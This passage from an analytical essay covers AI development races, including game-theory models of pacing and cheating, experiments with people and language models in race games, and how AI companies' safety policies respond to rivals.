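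| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Firm races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

With fixed speeds, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both firms race. But the firms can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh construct a pacing equilibrium in which firms pace when they are tied on the threshold, and any firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that started to race from a tie would gain no lead, because its rival would speed up too. Its payoff would be 0.345 instead of 0.4, so it keeps pacing.

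Whether the threat of a later race holds firms back depends on the hazard. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. If the hazard is lower than that, both firms do better racing than pacing together, so the prospect of a race deters neither. When only one firm speeds up, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 here. If the hazard is higher than that, a firm does worse by racing alone, even if its rival would never respond.

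| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; firms tied on the threshold never pace for good |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing; the strategy of always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the top range of hazard, a firm with a small lead would gain by slowing to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows, because the extra time in safety is worth more than the growth it gives up. If the hazard rises as the frontier moves further from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same amount.

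Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If *g* were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be in the top range. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises gently enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

The firms also have to start pacing in time. If they are tied above the threshold, they have to pause until the threshold catches up, and they are in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms earn more by racing forever if the pause would last longer than about 0.12 periods. In that case, they would keep racing even if they could commit to moving at the same speed. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the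 harm to society.

### Why one firm can't end the race by slowing down

At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer joint pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever won't slow down. In the paper's example, the leader is at the threshold, 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to half speed and the rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after 0.2 periods.

If the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing after drawing level, the leader has to race again too. It has gained a short safe interval but lost its lead, and this outcome is worth 0.3396 to it, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. If the rival instead begins to pace when it draws level, the slowdown is worth 0.3699.

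The rival does the same thing during the slowdown in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do afterward. Here, expecting the rival to defect later causes the leader to race now. Slowing down is better for the leader than racing forever if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to pace after catching up.

A large lead makes the leader less willing to slow down, because the rival takes longer to catch up. Until then, the leader gives up growth and earns less as the rival advances. With these numbers, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would not slow down immediately, even if it were certain that its rival would pace once it caught up. Developers of nearly equal strength may therefore find it easier to start pacing.

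### Models that rivals can't see

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In reality, a developer may have a more capable model than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a model stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*, and that it earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it.

A firm can now race in secret for *L* periods before its rival sees the result. By the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can match the firm's speed from then on but can't close the gap, so the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

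With the constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is still worth 0.4, and cheating is worth

0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4*L*).

The 0.4167 is a firm's payoff from racing if its rival never responds. An immediate response would reduce this by 0.0718, to the 0.3448 of an even race. The exponential term is the share of that penalty that remains if the response comes late. With no lag, cheating is clearly worse than pacing. Cheating is worth 0.395 with a lag of half a period and 0.410 with a lag of one period. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61 periods, so pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than that. At that lag, the cheater's profits are 36% higher than in an even race.

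The longest lag that allows pacing rises with the hazard:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing (periods) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Two developers that think the danger is moderate therefore need to see each other's work sooner than two that think it is severe. Converting these limits to months or years requires choosing the length of a period. If a period is one year, the firms discount the future at 300% a year and the limit of 0.61 periods is about seven months. If a period is ten years, they discount at 30% a year, the hazard is 9% a year, and the limit is about six years.

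A firm may thus benefit from letting outsiders see its internal AI models, because its rival then has less reason to suspect a hidden race and less opportunity to run one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside companies, such as METR, an organization that assesses AI models. Shorter lags can only help in this theoretical model, whereas better monitoring could also do harm in their earlier one.

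Assuming that hidden models are harmless and unprofitable probably makes pacing look better than it is. If a developer can use an internal model to speed up its research, its secret lead will grow faster than (1 − *g*)*L*. An internal model may also cause a disaster before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

A pause can shorten the time available to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, both of which stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but if it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

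In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, and after about 19 months the inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving their cost delays that point to about 32 months. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the example shows that a response fast enough in the first year of a pause can be too slow in the third.

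### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A developer that responds to cheating by racing also puts itself in danger. The threat to race deters a rival only if the rival believes the developer would carry it out. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this is easy to believe, because once the rival is going to race, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts its own program and 0.6 if it continues to wait. These figures assume a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country races and 40% if both do. With the other payoffs unchanged, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of catastrophe in a joint race exceeds 53%. Even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter a rival that knew this, because it could cheat without fear of a response.

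Gan also uses the risks from a scenario in which an immediate race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart development if the other country broke the pause, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. At the main example's inspection costs, an agreement could hold only from then until about month 10.

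This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a higher hazard makes pacing easier. The results differ because the models assume different gains for a lone racer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard makes cheating not worthwhile even if nobody responds, so pacing no longer requires a threat. In Gan's, a country that breaks out unanswered gains strategic control that may be worth a large risk. The more a developer believes that winning brings lasting dominance, the more its restraint depends on a threat that would not be credible under extreme danger.

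Even a credible threat to race may fail if the two sides can renegotiate. After someone cheats, both would do better to return to restraint than to race forever, and if they can foresee that agreement, the threat no longer deters cheating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found that the prospect of renegotiation limits how much cooperation is possible in many games. Theorists have differed on the size of the problem. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* attributes the contrasting results of earlier theories mainly to their different definitions of a credible threat.

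The repeated prisoner's dilemma allows a way to avoid this problem. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, van Damme (1986) showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation with punishments that benefit the punisher. Suppose a developer that cheats has to hold back for one year while the other races, after which both return to restraint. The other developer gets 5 that year instead of 3, so it would lose by cancelling the punishment. If each year counts 90% as much as the one before, cheating brings a total of 29.3, while restraint throughout brings 30. The cheater also does better by accepting the punishment at once than by delaying it.

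Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium similarly lets a follower catch up, after which both firms pace. They also show that, where racing forever is a credible threat, using that threat (a grim trigger) supports permanent pacing at exactly the same hazards. The milder response therefore supports pacing just as well, and it is safer in their model because a follower racing below the threshold adds no danger. In reality, a follower that cut corners on safety could still cause a disaster.

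### False alarms

A grim trigger is most dangerous when developers can mistake honest behavior for cheating, which can't happen in either of these models. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* eventually see each other's capabilities exactly, and inspectors in Gan's model never accuse an innocent country.

If each year brings a 5% chance that the two developers wrongly conclude that one of them has cheated, restraint under a grim trigger has only a 60% chance of lasting ten years, even if both are honest throughout. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and with next year counting 90% as much as this one, these false alarms reduce the value of the arrangement to each developer from 30 to 23.8.

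If the developers instead agree to race for two years after an alarm and then return to restraint, the arrangement is worth 28.4. Cheating would be worth 27.4, so the threat of a two-year race is still enough to deter it. But AI developers may not be able to return to restraint, because two years of racing might end in disaster or leave one of them too far ahead.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

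*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses a grim trigger to support a different kind of agreement. In the paper's model, a leading state and a laggard accumulate discoveries until one reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the contest. Neither state knows which discovery will bring it, so there is no known last round. Research by either state can also cause accidents that harm both.

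Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, they race. If both keep to the agreement, the leader is guaranteed to win, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to the leader that its threat to race stays credible. If the leader paid the laggard in money instead, the gap would grow until the threat was no longer credible and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would resume racing before then. In some cases, by backward induction, the two would never make the agreement.

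In one of the draft's examples, the agreement works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race to make concessions. Lowering the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 rules out an agreement at any gap, because the leader then has even less to fear. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement possible, though when the near-term benefits of AI are small, a large gap is enough to keep the laggard from racing.

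This agreement reduces danger by leaving only one state doing research. Unlike pacing, it doesn't slow the leader down. The laggard must accept that it will lose the contest, which may be hard if transformative AI would let the leader dominate it.

Stafford and Trager also tried versions in which one state can't observe the other. If the laggard can do research in secret, agreement is still possible for some parameter values, for instance when accidents are costly enough to deter it from cheating. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it instead shares one at each date on a fixed schedule. But research depends on luck, and an honest leader that goes a long time without a discovery may have nothing left to share when the next date comes. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the agreement collapses and the race begins.

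## Experiments with people and language models

The models above describe what a developer should do if it reasons well about its payoffs. Experiments can show whether people behave that way. They also let a researcher change one feature of a contest while holding the rest fixed, which nobody can do with the real AI race. Under the causal test described at the start, an experiment isolates the effect of anticipated defection if it changes what players expect of a rival but not the payoffs or the rival's actual behavior.

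### Striking first out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game in which the only gain from attacking is safety from attack. Two strangers start with 1,500 yen each, and either may press a button within 60 seconds. If neither presses, both keep all their money. The player who presses first loses 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press.

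Suppose a player thinks both would react equally fast. If the other player holds back, pressing brings 1,400 yen and holding back brings 1,500. If the other player presses, pressing brings 950 yen on average and holding back brings 500. Pressing is therefore the better choice only if the player thinks the other is more than 18% likely to press. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that this kind of game resembles a stag hunt.

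*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) replicated the experiment, and half of the 32 players pressed the button. In another version, only one player in each pair had a working button, so that player had nothing to fear. That player could still press it out of spite, to finish 900 yen ahead of the other, but only one of 26 did.

This comparison comes close to isolating anticipated defection. Players can't see each other's choices, so the partner's button matters mainly because of what a player thinks the partner might do. It may also change how a player feels about pressing their own, since hurting someone who can't retaliate is harder to excuse. The sample is also small, with only 26 players.

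Later experiments used different stakes. The 2017 replication, with 176 Japanese students, started each player with 1,000 yen, and Mifune and colleagues started each with 500. The third column below is calculated in the same way as above.

| Starting money | Share a victim keeps | Chance of attack above which pressing pays | Players who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 yen | 33% | 18% | 50%, and 30% in a second study |
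| 1,000 yen | 50% | 33% | 19% |
| 500 yen | 20% | 40% | About 40% |

Players pressed least often in the game where a victim kept the most money, even though they needed a stronger suspicion to justify pressing in the 500-yen game. Three experiments are too few to establish a pattern, but players may have cared more about how much they could lose than about the exact odds.

In the 1,000-yen game, players who pressed said they had worried more than the others that their partner would be faster (5.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Half of the 34 who pressed said they would have been happier if nobody had. But the experimenters asked these questions after the game, when players may have wanted to justify what they had done.

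Companies and governments decide in groups, so Mifune and colleagues also had teams of three play. Teams facing teams pressed about as often as individuals facing individuals. Teams facing a lone individual pressed about twice as often, perhaps because they thought a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike first. The researchers had wrongly expected people to press more often against a team than against an individual.

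*War or Peace?* (2017) reports on the same game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students, who saw only their opponent's national flag. Chinese students pressed 20 percentage points more often against Japanese opponents than against other Chinese. Japanese students pressed 25 points more often against Chinese opponents than against other Japanese. The Americans treated all three nationalities alike.

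In every country, students who expected more of their foreign opponents to press were more likely to press themselves. But people often assume that others will act as they do, so the students' own choices may have shaped the expectations they reported. Expecting an attack also did not always lead to one. The Americans expected about half of their opponents to press, twice the share needed to make pressing worthwhile, but players in these experiments often pressed less than they expected others to.

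A second experiment in *War or Peace?* came closer to changing expectations alone. The researchers randomly assigned 127 American adults to watch one of two CNN interviews, which presented US-Chinese economic ties as either beneficial or harmful. They matched the Americans' choices with choices students had made in the earlier experiment, so the interviews could not have affected what the opponents did.

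After the gloomier interview, Americans pressed 13 percentage points more often against Chinese than against Japanese opponents. After the friendlier one, the difference was 3 points. Viewers of the gloomier interview also expected 59% of Chinese opponents to press, compared with 51% among the others. The interview's effects on how viewers treated the Chinese and what they expected of them, both measured relative to the Japanese, fell just short of statistical significance. The gloomier interview also made viewers angrier about China's rise, and this anger accounted for part of its effect on their choices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expecting an attack from the effect of anger.

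All of these games last a single round. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players earn money over many rounds. In any round, either player can "deactivate" the other, who then loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on and can't retaliate. A player who expects an attack in a later round therefore has a reason to strike now. Abbink and de Haan ran four treatments to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it. They also found that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

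Together, these games are good evidence that fear of being attacked can lead people to attack someone they would rather leave alone. They are weaker evidence about AI developers, because a successful strike in the games ends the danger from the other player. A developer that speeds up doesn't disable its rival, and may make the rival speed up too.

### Cooperation with a known last round

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) tests whether cooperation unravels from a known last round. It reanalyzes five earlier experiments with 340 participants and adds a new one. Participants played the whole repeated game several times with different partners, which gave them a chance to learn.

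Some earlier researchers had found that cooperation broke down sooner as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller had found that it lasted longer. Embrey and colleagues attribute these conflicting results to two opposing trends. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate until a particular round, as long as their partner does too, and to defect from then on, which reduces early defections. But once players have settled into such strategies, they gradually start defecting in earlier rounds.

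The second trend supports backward induction but is slow. Simulations based on the participants' learning suggest that some cooperation may survive even after long experience if the payoffs favor it. First-round cooperation rose with experience in eight- or ten-round games but was close to zero in two-round games.

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation because they make it worthwhile even with a rival who is less likely to cooperate. With the payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 used earlier, suppose each player either follows a grim trigger or always defects. Following a grim trigger is worthwhile in a five-round game if the rival is at least 22% likely to do the same. In a ten-round game, 11% is enough. When Embrey and colleagues changed the number of rounds but kept the value of cooperation constant, first-round cooperation stayed about the same. This suggests that longer games don't encourage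 cooperation just because players find it hard to reason back from a distant end.

The reason the first defection moves earlier as players gain experience is less clear. A player whose last partner defected in round eight may defect in round seven of the next game because they expect another defection in round eight. The player may also have learned that defecting near the end earns more, whatever the partner plans to do. Players learn both from the same games. AI developers will not get to run the same race many times with new rivals, so they would have to foresee the shift toward earlier defection rather than learn it through practice.

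### The AI race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a contest designed to resemble AI development. Two players represent companies, and in each round they choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earns 1 point per round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

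The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they are level. A winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all its points, but the loser never does. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

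The table gives one player's expected points in a race of average length, nine rounds, if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, the totals form a stag hunt. In the 60% version, a player should choose Safe only if its rival is at least 68% likely to choose Safe too, but in the 90% version a 3% chance is enough.

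Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move creates a 10% risk of a setback but raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 99. A player may therefore choose Unsafe just to win, without fearing the rival. This game is thus less suited than the preemptive strike game to isolating the effect of anticipated defection.

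Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's taste for gambling would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, although the stag hunt calculation suggests a large difference. They chose it 64% of the time at 10%, a version the researchers added later.

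The best-known results come from an additional, unplanned analysis. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But in the regression planned in advance, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance. Accounting for those differences matters because two players who have drifted into Unsafe play together can each appear to be responding to the other's last move.

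The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controls for the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

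Even a strong response to the rival's last move would not show that players anticipated defection. A player who answers one Unsafe move with another may expect the rival to keep racing, but may instead be retaliating, copying the rival or trying to catch up, without predicting the rival's next move. Choices alone don't show which motive applies, and Fernández Domingos and Han did not measure beliefs during the race. They asked afterward, in an open question, whether players had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but they did not use the answers in their regressions.

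First-round choices are better evidence of what players expect than later ones, because players have no earlier move to respond to. Many players chose Unsafe in that round, but they may have acted out of ambition as well as fear.

The game grew out of evolutionary models of AI races, beginning with *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2020). Simulated players in these models tend to copy strategies that have earned more, so racing can spread without anyone forecasting what a rival will do. Fernández Domingos and Han built a version in which players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or copy the rival after opening with either. This version came closest to the human choices when simulated players only weakly favored the more profitable strategies and often switched at random.

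Role-play exercises allow for more of the bargaining and surprise of a real race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, and describes how races destabilized the simulated world. Without a comparison group, such exercises can suggest explanations for racing but can't test them.

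### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. Five of the seven are small, low-cost models, although the paper describes them all as frontier models. The table shows how often the five small models chose Unsafe. The figures for people come from Fernández Domingos and Han and leave out the first round.

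| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose Unsafe in 33% and 22% of the first five rounds. Opus 5 was especially rigid, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

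Pham and colleagues also sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven. Every race by Opus 5 fit one of two patterns, as did 93% of Sonnet 5's, and three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's.

A language model can choose Unsafe about as often as people do and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe in 54% of the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people. But the rival's last move supplied only 7% of the information that a statistical model used to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices, compared with 48% for people. Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51%, but chose Unsafe far less often. Even for people, these predictions were only slightly better than chance.

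It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models may have done better or worse.

The experiments with larger groups covered only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts, so these figures don't test the theoretical claim that more rivals make restraint harder.

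Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of their company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's taste for risk, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played.

Another set of prompts described the executive as believing either that rival companies do best through mutual restraint or that each can gain only at the others' expense. These prompts come closer to testing anticipated defection, but Pham and colleagues report results only for the risk prompts. Describing the executive this way might also change a model's goals, not only its expectations.

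A researcher who used these models in place of people could therefore find almost any amount of racing, depending on the model and the prompt. The models might still be a cheap way to try out an experiment before running it with people.

### Varying only the expectation

To settle the causal question, an experimenter would have to vary what players hear about their rival's future behavior and keep everything else the same. A modified AI race game could do this by having earlier participants write complete plans for a race, including how they would respond to Unsafe moves. Each new player would then face one of these plans, chosen at random from those that begin with several Safe rounds.

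Before starting, every new player would read ten real plans, all of which begin with several Safe rounds. The experimenter would give half of the players mostly plans that switch to Unsafe in round six whatever the other side does, and the other half mostly plans that stay Safe as long as the other side does. Both groups would face the same mix of rivals, so only their expectations would differ. To check that the plans had changed those expectations, the experimenter would ask each player how likely the rival was to choose Unsafe in each round, and pay for accurate answers.

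The payoffs would also need to change so that a setback hurt both companies and beating a Safe rival brought less than staying level with it. A player would then have little reason to choose Unsafe except fear of the rival. Since progress accumulates, a player who expected the rival to speed up in round six would still have a reason to build a lead in round one.

The main result would be the first-round choice, when players have no earlier move to punish and no gap to close. If players warned of a later switch chose Unsafe more often, the expected defection would have caused them to race. The experiment would need about 170 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share choosing Unsafe. That is roughly as many players in total as Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed. The experimenter could also move the switch to an earlier or later round to measure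 how far ahead people react to a defection they expect.

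## How companies' plans and safety rules allow for rivals' defection

People at AI companies have written down what they expected of their rivals and how they planned to respond, both in private emails and in published safety rules. These documents offer evidence of how expectations affect companies' behavior, which researchers can't test by assigning expectations to companies at random.

### OpenAI's founding emails

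In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). Google already owned DeepMind, Hassabis's laboratory. That December, Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI.

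Altman reasoned that Google would keep developing AI whatever others did, so staying out of the field wouldn't prevent AI and would only leave it to Google. The argument also depends on the belief that success for Google would be worse than success for someone else, which Musk held strongly. "If they win, it will be really bad news," he wrote of DeepMind. According to Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, Musk was concerned that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

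Starting a rival laboratory also gave DeepMind a reason to respond. Altman wrote that he had just heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day "to try to kill it". If he was right, the competition for researchers intensified before OpenAI had built anything.

OpenAI's founders also planned for restraint. In a November 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The proposal made no exception for cases where Google released something similar first.

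These emails are better evidence of motive than a speech at Davos, because Altman wasn't writing for the public. But he wanted Musk's support, and Musk's hostility to DeepMind gave Altman a reason to emphasize Google. The emails also can't show whether Altman would have stayed out of AI if he had believed Google would stop.

### Limits, promises and escape clauses

A company that writes safety rules has to decide what it will do if a rival ignores such rules. It can set an *unconditional limit*, which it keeps whatever its rivals do. It can make a *conditional promise* to hold back if its rivals also hold back. Or it can hold back by default but include an *escape clause* that lets it relax its rules if its rivals don't hold back.

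A conditional promise leaves a company free to proceed until it has evidence that its rivals are being careful, while an escape clause requires it to hold back until it has evidence that they aren't. The difference matters when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing. Two companies that make only conditional promises may each wait for the other to hold back first, whereas two companies with escape clauses both start out restrained. But a company with an escape clause may keep holding back for some time after a rival has secretly begun to race.

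On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced an unconditional limit on risk with a policy that it could relax in response to a rival. It had previously said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. According to Fortune, safety experts were split over the changes to the framework, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

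It is unclear whether the clause still applies in December 2026. In a separate document about its legal obligations, published in May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI told reporters in August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels described there. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* classified a new model under it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a further framework, for safety arguments made before training, as unfinished.

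### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic kept an unconditional limit for longer. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes that commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This is a slight overstatement, because a footnote in the May 2025 version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

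On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund called this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

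Anthropic states in writing that it changed its rules because of what it expected rivals to do later. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, takes effect only after a rival has released a model. Anthropic's executives did not always distinguish between what rivals might do and what they had already done. One told *Time*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That could refer to what rivals were already doing.

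Anthropic replaced the old limit with two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or are helping to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
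- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a case that recurs throughout the debate, where a rival is close behind and may or may not be careful. If three rivals are close, and each has an independent 80% chance of being careful and able to prove it, there is only a 51% chance that the condition for the second promise is met. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment. These commitments remain in the version in effect since July 8, 2026.

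Anthropic's promise to delay when well ahead resembles the result of Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader with a large enough lead does better to proceed carefully even if its rival races. But under this promise, a rival can end the delay by catching up. To keep Anthropic careful for longer, a rival would have to stay behind, which few companies would choose to do.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is most like a conditional promise, though a loose one. Google DeepMind revised the framework that September, so the earlier wording may not reflect its commitments in December 2026.

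| Rule | Form | Introduced | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release nothing above "medium risk" | Unconditional limit | Before April 2025 | Replaced in April 2025 |
| OpenAI: may relax if a rival releases without comparable safeguards | Escape clause | April 2025 | Unclear; in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework |
| Anthropic: stop training if safeguards are inadequate | Nearly unconditional limit | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 |
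| Anthropic: delay if well ahead, or if all close rivals are careful | Conditional promises | February 2026 | In effect, in the version of July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind: adoption may depend on other developers | Loose conditional promise | By February 2025 | Unclear; revised in September 2025 |

### How an escape clause can feed the fear it answers

An escape clause protects a company from being the only one to hold back. It can also deter a rival, as a grim trigger does, because a rival that knows OpenAI will match its lower standards has less to gain by lowering them.

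But a rival that reads the clause also learns that OpenAI's restraint may end, and that OpenAI will decide when, since it judges for itself whether another company's safeguards are "comparable". OpenAI could relax its rules because of what one company did, even if another company had stayed careful. If the careful company has an escape clause too, it may then relax its own rules in response.

The risk grows with the number of developers. If five developers each have a 5% chance in a given year of releasing a model whose safeguards the others consider inadequate, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. If all five have escape clauses and use them, one such release can loosen everyone's rules, whereas the other four would stay as careful as before if they had unconditional limits and kept to them. A company that works this out has a reason to prepare for a race even if it is 95%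 confident that each rival will avoid such a release that year.

OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger. The company must announce any adjustment, so it cannot relax its safeguards quietly, and it must keep them stronger than the rival's, which rules out a contest to have the weakest. Even so, every company could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to meet, since a second dangerous model adds less risk when a similar one is already available.

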